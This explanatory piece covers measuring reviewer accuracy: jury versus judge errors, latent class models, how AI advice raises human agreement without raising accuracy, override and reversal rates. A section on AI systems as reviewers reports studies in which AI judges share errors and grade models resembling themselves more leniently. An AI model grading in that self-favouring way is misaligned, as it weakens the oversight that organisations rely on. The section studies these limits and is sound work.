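An overall accuracy figure adds together two very different mistakes. Spencer estimated them separately with a more elaborate model, which also used the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. By this estimate, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. A later paper, Spencer's *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007), sets the figures for juries beside those for judges:

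| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 83% | 88% |
| Not-guilty defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |

The judges are more accurate overall, but an innocent defendant would do better with a jury, if these estimates are right. The table also explains how juries can have a higher error rate for innocent defendants than for guilty ones and still make fewer wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. The model puts only about 28 of every 100 defendants in the not-guilty group. Juries convict a quarter of those 28, which makes 7 wrongful convictions, and acquit 14% of the other 72, which makes about 10 wrongful acquittals.

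The same thing can happen in a health plan, where physicians who are 95% accurate might make all their mistakes by approving unnecessary care, or all of them by refusing care that the rules cover. If only 10% of requests come from patients who meet a strict criterion, physicians who err only by refusing care would turn down half of the patients entitled to the treatment.

Spencer's separate estimates are much less reliable than the overall one. The 25% estimate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so values from about 11% to 39% are plausible even if the model is right. Dropping five of the 271 trials analyzed, all convictions in which the jury had rated the evidence as weak, reduced it to 17%. Spencer called the estimates "no basis for action other than future studies".

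### Latent class models

The separate error rates come from a latent class model, which treats the right answer as a hidden category and infers it from the pattern of the reviewers' answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the version most used for reviewers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, because they wanted to measure errors in patient records. In their data, anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

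The model estimates how common each right answer is, how often each reviewer gives each answer when a particular answer is right, and how probable each answer is for each case. For the health plan, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every file, such as the majority decision.
2. Compare each physician's decisions with the provisional answers, to estimate how often that physician wrongly approves and how often wrongly denies.
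3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each file deserved a denial.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step can overrule a majority. Suppose 10% of requests deserve denial, and each physician denies 90% of those and 5% of the others. If two physicians deny a request and a third approves it, the probability that it deserved denial is 79%. Now suppose the third physician denies 99% of the requests that deserve denial and still denies 5% of the others. That physician's approval is then strong evidence that the request did not deserve denial, and the probability falls to 27%.

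Two physicians reviewing one set of cases do not provide enough information to estimate their error rates. The five unknowns are the share of requests that deserve denial and two error rates for each physician. The two-by-two table has four cells, but their shares must add up to 100%, so it supplies only three independent facts. With a third physician, there are seven unknowns and eight possible answer patterns, which supply seven independent facts, exactly enough. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy: A "Rule of Three"* gives the corresponding condition for repeated use of one test, which is at least three observations per person.

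*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two tests or reviewers by using two groups of cases. The disease must be more common in one group than in the other, while each test's error rates must be the same in both. The two tables of results then provide six independent numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns. The paper's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infected people. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

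Joseph Gastwirth and M. D. Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to Kalven and Zeisel's trials in 1998, with burglary and car theft as the two groups. They assumed that guilt was more common among defendants in one group, but that neither judges' nor juries' error rates differed between the groups. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and convicted about 1% of those who were not guilty. They estimated that judges convicted none of the defendants who were not guilty, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. The model classed only 8% of the burglary defendants and 19% of the car theft defendants as not guilty, so the trials contained very little information about verdicts for such defendants.

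Latent class models also have the problem of the two roots. Swapping the labels "deserves denial" and "deserves approval", along with their error rates, produces a second solution that fits just as well. Analysts have to use prior knowledge to rule it out. Pullin and colleagues' software does this with a weak starting assumption that reviewers are right about 60% of the time.

### When several reviewers make the same mistake

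A basic latent class model also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less reasonable for two physicians who took the same training course. When reviewers' errors are linked, the model tends to treat their shared mistakes as correct, because that best explains their matching answers.

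*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes two studies in which researchers could compare a latent class model's estimates with known answers. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. The model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 13% of people with normal hearing, but the true figure was 40%. The other two tests' error rates were also well above the model's estimates.

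In the other study, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F, and the researchers checked the answers against university records. The model estimated that the first question missed 2% of the people with such a grade, but the records showed that it missed 26%. A graduate who has forgotten a bad grade, or doesn't want to report it, can easily give the same wrong answer to a reworded question, and the model can't detect such errors because the answers are consistent.

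Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes from the existing ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as checkers of other models' output. Every checker missed the same 26% of the invalid items, and all 14 caught only 2%. Checkers that erred independently could not produce both figures, whatever their individual error rates. If each independently missed half of the invalid items, all 14 would miss only about one in 16,000. Some items were evidently hard for all of the checkers, so a unanimous verdict from them was weaker evidence than 14 independent verdicts would have been.

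More complex models allow for linked errors, but researchers can rarely tell from the data what form the link takes. *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* finds that choosing between such models is difficult in most practical situations, but becomes easier when researchers check some of the cases against a reference standard.

A health plan can do this without any model, by sending a random sample of the files on which its physicians agreed to an expert panel. For yes-or-no decisions with one right answer, the average error rate of the two physicians follows directly:

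average error rate = *A* × (share of agreed decisions that are wrong) + (1 − *A*) ÷ 2

The second term can be calculated without the panel, because exactly one physician is wrong on each file where they disagree. Suppose agreement is 90% and the panel finds two wrong decisions among 100 agreed files. The estimated error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 5% = 6.8%. Because the panel found so few errors, the true share of agreed decisions that are wrong could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would make the error rate 11.3%.

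The check also tests the simple formula. If the physicians' errors were independent and equally common, 90% agreement would leave only about 3 wrong decisions in every 1,000 agreed files, so finding 2 in 100 is already good evidence of shared error. But the panel must be more reliable than the physicians and must not share their misunderstanding. In a review of these methods, Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that even a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis.

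### When the rule allows more than one answer

All of these calculations assume that each case has one right answer, but some rules do not supply one. The plan's rule for rehabilitation stays depends on whether the patient is "likely" to manage the therapy. Two physicians may both read the file correctly and put her chances at 65%, but one takes "likely" to mean more than 50% and approves the stay, while the other takes it to mean at least 80% and denies it. If the policy never defines the word, neither decision is an error, and *p* has no meaning for this case.

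Judges and juries may disagree partly because they apply different thresholds of proof. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges need less evidence to convict than juries do. Kalven and Zeisel had earlier attributed some of the disagreement to different interpretations of "reasonable doubt", a phrase that allows more than one threshold. If a verdict is correct when it properly applies the legal standard, both judge and jury may have been correct in some of the 23% of newer trials where they disagreed.

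Online moderation has many such rules. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, scored more than 193,000 Reddit moderation decisions in two ways. The usual method counts a decision as right if it matches the human label, while their alternative counts it as right if it can be justified under the community's written rules. The results differed by 33 to 46.6 percentage points. The rules supported about 80% of the AI model's apparent misses.

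O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the rules that differed in detail. More specific rules reduced their measure of ambiguity by 10.8 points but barely changed their measure of how many decisions were defensible. This suggests that some disagreement comes from the wording of the rules and would persist however carefully moderators worked.

However, defensibility is a lower standard than correctness. The vaguer a rule is, the more decisions it can justify, so an organisation could raise its score by writing worse rules. Two people could post the same joke and receive opposite decisions, both defensible. Measuring agreement between reviewers would expose that inconsistency, which is a good reason to report agreement alongside any measure of defensibility.

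Assigning every case a single right answer can also distort comparisons between AI systems. Developers often test an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' output, by how often it matches a single label derived from several people's ratings. If ten people split six to four and the label records only the majority answer, a judge that gives the minority answer loses as much credit as one that disagrees with all ten people when they are unanimous. Keeping the individual ratings preserves the difference between these cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that testing judges against single labels can select one that performs up to 34% worse than a judge chosen by other methods.

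Discussion between reviewers corrects oversights and can also reveal unclear rules. If two physicians have both read everything and still differ, the rule is the more likely cause, and someone with authority over it has to decide what it means. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes this problem in the labelling of customer-service conversations handled by AI agents. The guideline did not specify whether an agent still had to carry out a change that the customer had fully confirmed before ending the conversation. The labelling team decided that it did, added this to the guideline and applied it to all seven affected conversations, with a written reason for each.

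This kind of clarification raises agreement whichever meaning the organisation picks. The health plan could define "likely" as better than even or as near certain, and its physicians would decide more consistently either way. Under the second definition, they would also refuse many more patients.

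## What happens to agreement when reviewers see the AI's answer

Suppose two physicians and an AI system are each right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent. When the physicians work without the AI, they are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of decisions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%.

The health plan then shows both physicians the AI's answer. Each of them, independently of the other, adopts it on three files in four and keeps their own answer on the rest. Their accuracy doesn't change, because 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 80% is still 80%. Their agreement rate rises in two parts:

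- Both adopt the AI's answer on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of files, and on these they always agree.
- On the other 43.75%, at least one physician keeps their own answer. The two answers then come from independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, so they match on 68% of these files. That adds 0.4375 × 68% = 29.75%.

Total agreement is 86%. The formula for independent reviewers converts this to an accuracy of ½ × (1 + √(2 × 0.86 − 1)), or 92%. A quality team that used it would report a 12-percentage-point gain in accuracy even though the physicians were no more accurate than before.

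When the physicians agree, they are also more likely to be wrong if they have seen the AI's answer. Without the AI, they agree on 68 of every 100 files and are both wrong on 4 of those (6%). With it, they agree on 86 and are both wrong on 13 (15%). Each physician still makes 20 errors per 100 files, but far more of those errors are now shared, and comparing the two physicians' decisions cannot reveal shared errors.

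The same calculation works for a better or a worse AI:

| | Physicians' accuracy | Agreement rate | Accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| With an AI that is right 70% of the time | 72.5% | 84% | 91% |
| With an AI that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| With an AI that is right 90% of the time | 87.5% | 88% | 94% |

The worst AI in the table lowers the physicians' accuracy but raises their agreement by 16 points. The three systems are hard to tell apart by agreement rates alone.

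Real reviewers don't adopt advice at random. If they can tell good advice from bad, they may gain from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers can tell the difference.

### Experiments that measured agreement and accuracy together

In several recent studies, AI advice raised both agreement and accuracy. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight French pathologists to grade 115 slides of tissue from the larynx. The four grades ran from normal tissue to invasive cancer, and two other experts had set the reference grades. Each pathologist graded every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's grade shown and once without. With the AI's grade, average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74, and accuracy in identifying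 invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7%. Accuracy for the other three grades rose by between 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

With the AI's help, the pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancerous slides, compared with about 54 without it. More than half of the remaining misses were on the six slides, out of 39, where the AI had also missed the cancer. The pathologists missed it in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides, or 40%, but in only about 6% of readings where the AI had found it. Part of the difference arises because the six slides were hard for everyone, with crushed tissue, awkward cuts or a normal-looking surface above the tumour. But in five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI.

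Reviewers can also become more accurate with help from an AI that is less accurate than they are. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven British radiologists looked for fractures in X-rays of 48 children with a disease that makes bones brittle. Alone, the radiologists were right on 83.4% of examinations and the AI on 74.8%. With the AI's output, the radiologists were right on 90.7%.

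The seven radiologists improved by following the AI selectively. When they changed their decision about an image, they moved towards the AI's answer about three times in four, and 83% of those moves were correct. Most of the benefit came from withdrawing reports of fractures that were not there. The share of individual real fractures they found fell slightly, from 79.9% to 77.1%. All seven read the images first without the AI and then with it at least eight weeks later, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

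Reviewers can agree more after seeing an AI's answer and still often be wrong. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists assessed the location, intensity and quantity of stain in tissue samples. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, rose from 0.63 to 0.70 after they saw an AI's suggestions. Both values count as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. Accuracy also improved, but only to 70% for location, 60% for intensity and 56% for quantity.

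The gains in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* were more even. Kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The three less experienced clinicians also got better at telling broken hips from healthy ones. Their average score rose from 0.735 to 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Agreement between reviewers stays the same when the AI's advice doesn't change their answers. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, agreement among six radiologists was similar without AI software (kappa 0.584) and with it (0.573). Each radiologist's own scores were almost identical with and without the software, with a kappa above 0.95. The agreement figures don't show why, since the radiologists may have correctly judged that the software had little to add, or they may have ignored it.

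### Agreement between a person and the AI

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) brings together four medical experiments with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In each experiment, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Researchers can therefore separate agreement that already existed from agreement that the advice produced.

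| | Endoscopy | Spinal X-ray | Heart tracing (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Errors among the matching decisions | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Rise in chance-adjusted agreement with the AI after seeing its answer | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI-assisted decisions needed to prevent one error | 12 | 6 | 5 | 19 |

The top row varies by only ten points, but the rows below vary widely. Clinicians matched the AI about equally often in the endoscopy and ECG studies, yet the matching decisions were wrong more than twice as often in the ECG study. The X-ray and MRI studies also had similar match rates, but in the X-ray study the AI changed many more minds and prevented errors about three times as efficiently.

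In the MRI study, the radiologists were 79% accurate before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI was 80% accurate. Two independent sources with those accuracies would match on about 67% of yes-or-no cases. The observed match rate was 71%, so the advice can have had little influence. When the radiologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, they were also far more likely to keep their answer than to switch. A hospital that reported "71% agreement with the AI" might give the impression that its radiologists relied heavily on the system, when they had mostly reached the same answers on their own.

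The X-ray results are the least certain of the four because they come from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The other three studies used simulated AI systems whose accuracy the researchers had fixed in advance.

### How the screen presents the advice

Agreement also depends on how much effort it takes to reject the AI's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled texts in tasks where opinions can reasonably differ. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the items without assistance, and on 38% when labels from the language model GPT-4 were already filled in. A health plan's physicians may likewise agree more often if their form opens with "criteria not met" already ticked than if they have to tick the box themselves.

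In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors in place. Two such reviewers could therefore agree more often than two sceptical ones but be less accurate.

Some of the extra agreement may be useful. When people mark where an event begins and ends in a video, they often differ by a second or two for no good reason, and a suggested boundary removes that difference. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with AI suggestions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper recommends measuring agreement on boundaries separately from agreement on what the event is, because annotators who adopt the AI's description have changed their judgement about the content. A health plan could likewise measure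 its physicians' agreement on how many days to approve separately from their agreement on whether to approve the stay.

### When the advice is wrong

The physicians in the opening example are right 80% of the time with or without the AI, but when they see its answer, their accuracy depends heavily on whether that answer is right. When the AI is right, they are right on 95% of files. When it is wrong, they can be right only by keeping their own answer. They do so a quarter of the time, and their own answer is correct 80% of the time, so they are right on 0.25 × 80% = 20% of these files.

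A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced almost exactly this pattern. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers normally rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

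Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2023 trial with 457 American hospital clinicians. Advice from a deliberately biased AI reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%.

Later studies also vary. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, although the AI's feedback helped both groups overall. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their readers ten correct suggestions in a row, which may partly explain why their effect was larger. People who use a real system that is usually right have a similar experience over months, so the larger effect may be relevant to such systems.

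When an AI repeats a person's mistake, the person can miss correct advice shown on the same screen. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave a first answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, teams using the AI systems did better than either the teams or the systems alone, and they rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong first answer and a correct answer was also available, the team failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. The players treated the AI's agreement as evidence that they were right, although its stated confidence was almost no help in deciding who was right when the players and the AI disagreed.

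A health plan can look for these effects with a modest change to its quality check. It runs blinded double review on a random share of files, and has experts decide those files and a comparable set that physicians decided with the AI's help. If agreement on yes-or-no decisions is higher with the AI but accuracy is the same, both physicians are wrong in half of the extra agreements. The plan should also report accuracy separately for files the AI got wrong, because an overall average can hide a drop as large as the one in the example.

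### AI systems as reviewers

Organisations can also save money by having a second AI system check the first, or by letting several vote. Evidence shows that even systems from different companies often fail on the same cases, so they are less independent as reviewers than they may look.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between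 the models.

With yes-or-no decisions, two wrong answers always match, so what matters is how often the systems are wrong on the same file. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two systems both accept:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Suppose two systems each approve 20% of the requests that a plan should deny. Both would approve 4% of those requests if their errors were independent, and 4% + 0.36 × 16% = 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36.

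Choosing systems that differ more helps only a little. If the correlation falls to 0.26, both systems still approve 8.2% of those requests. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each system's error rate falls from 20% to 15%, both approve 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result when they tested 15 models on statements with known answers, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

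Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

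Repeated answers from one model are not independent reviews either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and concluded that consistent answers indicate correctness only under some conditions. A model can repeat the same mistake because it has memorised a misleading shortcut or favours answers in a certain position in the list.

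*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from Llama, a competitor. Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test with a known answer key, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

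AI judges can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified why pupils were struggling in 100 pieces of mathematics tutoring. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and an agreed set of human labels.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how relying on AI judges can make a system look safer than it is. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations and had four AI models respond. A good response would recognise that information was missing. On a sample of 50 responses, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. One judge, GPT-5.5, found unjustified confidence in 14% of its own responses to the full set of conversations, but the other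 three judges found it in 30% of those responses.

Still, the clinicians mostly agreed with the judges when the judges were unanimous. All four judges approved 31 of the sampled responses, of which the stricter clinician accepted 74% and the other 84%. All four rejected six, and neither clinician accepted any of those. But kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47, so how lenient the judges appear depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the less strict clinician.

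An organisation can detect some shared errors without paying an expert. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. A plan could ask each of its two systems, in separate queries, whether a file shows that a patient meets the criterion and whether it shows that she does not. This check gives a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both systems confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

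### What an override rate measures

When a person makes the final decision, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the person rejects. Consider two invented plans, each with 1,000 recommendations and 20 overrides:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that are right | 980 | 800 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 (0.5%) | 16 (2%) |
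| AI recommendations that are wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 15 (75%) | 4 (2%) |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 99% | 78.8% |

Plan A has an excellent AI and physicians who catch most of its mistakes. Plan B has a poor AI and physicians who override at random. Both would report that their physicians override 2% of recommendations. The useful figures are the two percentages in brackets for each plan:

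overrides of wrong advice = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations

overrides of right advice = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations

An attentive reviewer scores high on the first and low on the second. If the two are equal, the reviewer cannot tell good advice from bad.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who overrides 30% of its recommendations. If the person overrides exactly the wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If the person overrides only right ones, accuracy falls to 40%. For yes-or-no decisions, their equations reduce to a simple rule:

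final accuracy = AI accuracy + share of correct overrides − share of wrong overrides

People therefore improve on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are correct. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, more experienced readers came closer to that threshold. Consultants agreed with the AI on 84% of readings and were right in 45% of their disagreements with it, while junior residents agreed on 81% and were right in 33%. Even the consultants would have had more correct readings if they had always followed the AI, mainly because they had missed cancers that it found.

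The rule counts every mistake equally, which may not match what the organisation cares about. The French pathologists disagreed with their AI in 32% of cases, and only about 30% of those disagreements corrected a mistake by the AI. But in many of their own mistakes, the pathologists confused normal tissue with mild abnormality, which had little effect on treatment. They also corrected all three slides on which the AI had wrongly reported invasive cancer, and a few corrections like these may matter more than many trivial errors.

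To calculate the two useful figures, the organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can send an expert panel a random sample of recommendations, including ones that staff followed. But if the AI is right 98% of the time, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 wrong recommendations. An estimate that staff override 75% of them would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

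A cheaper method is to take closed files with known answers, attach wrong recommendations to some, and mix them into a practice queue, where no patient's care is affected. Staff who recognise the exercise may be more careful than usual, so the result is probably a best case.

### Override rates in the field

Some published reversal rates for government systems are very low. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. Clerks changed the assigned group in fewer than 1% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from the system's result in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police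 use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's automatic score in 95% of cases.

These figures make it implausible that staff often acted as a check on the systems, but they do not measure how many wrong scores staff let through. A 3.2% override rate would be adequate if about 3% of scores were wrong and staff had found those, but alarming if 20% were wrong.

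Doctors override medication warnings far more often. In a 2014 study of American outpatient clinics, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 53% of the warnings they saw when prescribing drugs. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Staff at a plan who saw only the 53% figure might take it as a sign of independent judgement, even though many of the doctors had dismissed warnings they should have followed.

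Two American studies investigated whether overrides improved decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the families, which an AI-only process would have ignored.

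*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a less favourable result for judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. It estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance, and that the other 10% did better. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the estimates depend on comparisons between judges. A single override rate for the whole court would combine the judges who improved on the algorithm with the much larger number who did not.

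### Override rates as evidence of human involvement

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may want to use its override rate to show that people make the decisions. The European data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it does not meet this requirement.

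In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to override the output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

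None of these documents sets an override rate that would prove real involvement. Under the UK guidance, a very low rate is a reason to ask for other evidence. A health plan could provide records of which documents the physician opened, a provisional decision the physician recorded before seeing the AI's answer, and results from practice files with wrong recommendations. A higher override rate would not replace this evidence. If an AI is right 95% of the time and physicians reject a random 5% of its recommendations without opening a file, the plan can report regular overrides, but its decisions will be less accurate, at 90.5%.

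## Defining and computing a reversal rate

Unlike an override, a reversal may come months after the plan decides, be made by a different office, and cover only part of what the patient asked for. Anyone computing a reversal rate therefore has to decide which outcomes count as reversals, what to divide them by, what to treat as one unit, and how long to wait for appeals to finish.

### Which outcomes count

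Suppose the health plan's appeals office closes 100 appeals in a quarter. It approves the whole request in 40 of them and part of it in 15. It sends 10 back to the first department for a new decision (a remand). It settles 5 by offering something else, such as therapy at home instead of a rehabilitation stay. Patients win another 5 by default because the plan missed its deadline. The office confirms the denial in the remaining 25. The plan could report a reversal rate of 40% by counting only full approvals, or 75% by counting everything except confirmed denials.

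Partial changes count as reversals, so the full and partial approvals, settlements and defaults add up to 65 reversals. The remands should stay on a separate line until they have a result. The defaults should also have their own line, because nobody checked whether those denials were right.

Approvals after resubmission are easy to miss. If the plan denies a stay because a form is missing, the hospital may send a new request with the form instead of appealing. If the plan approves that request, its records show one denial, one approval and no reversal, although the patient waited, as they would have during an appeal. To find these cases, the plan has to link requests for the same patient and service.

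Partial reversals and remands can make up much of a reversal rate. In *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (1992), Jon Newman, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, reviewed two years of that court's decisions on appeals from federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. He counted any change to the trial court's judgment as a reversal. In 243 challenges to sentences under the federal guidelines, the court upheld 194, sent 29 back for further findings or clarification, and rejected at least part of the sentence in 20. The reversal rate is 20% with the remands and 8% without them. Across all 689 criminal decisions, the court changed something in 19% but threw out a conviction on at least one charge in only 7%.

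### The denominator

Medicare Advantage shows how much the denominator matters. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 7.7% of requests wholly or partly, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Those percentages imply about 380,000 reversals, which give three very different rates:

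| Reversals divided by | Approximate number | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 470,000 | 80.7% |
| Denials | 4.1 million | 9.3% |
| All requests | 52.8 million | 0.7% |

The second and third rates follow from the first:

reversals per denial = appeal rate × reversals per appeal = 11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%

reversals per request = denial rate × reversals per denial = 7.7% × 9.3% = 0.7%

A reversal rate can be computed as a share of all decisions or of appealed decisions only. An insurer could truthfully report that appeals change fewer than one decision in a hundred, even when four appeals in five succeed, as a patient group might report. Neither figure is an error rate, since both depend on who appeals.

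Changing the denominator can even reverse a ranking. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to the private plans, requires prior authorization for a few services. KFF gives the 2022 appeal figures for three of them, from which the last column follows:

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
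| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Denials of medical equipment look the least reliable of the three when reversals are counted per appeal, but the most reliable when they are counted per denial. Almost nobody appealed them, so the 63.9% reversal rate per appeal describes a tiny and probably unusual group.

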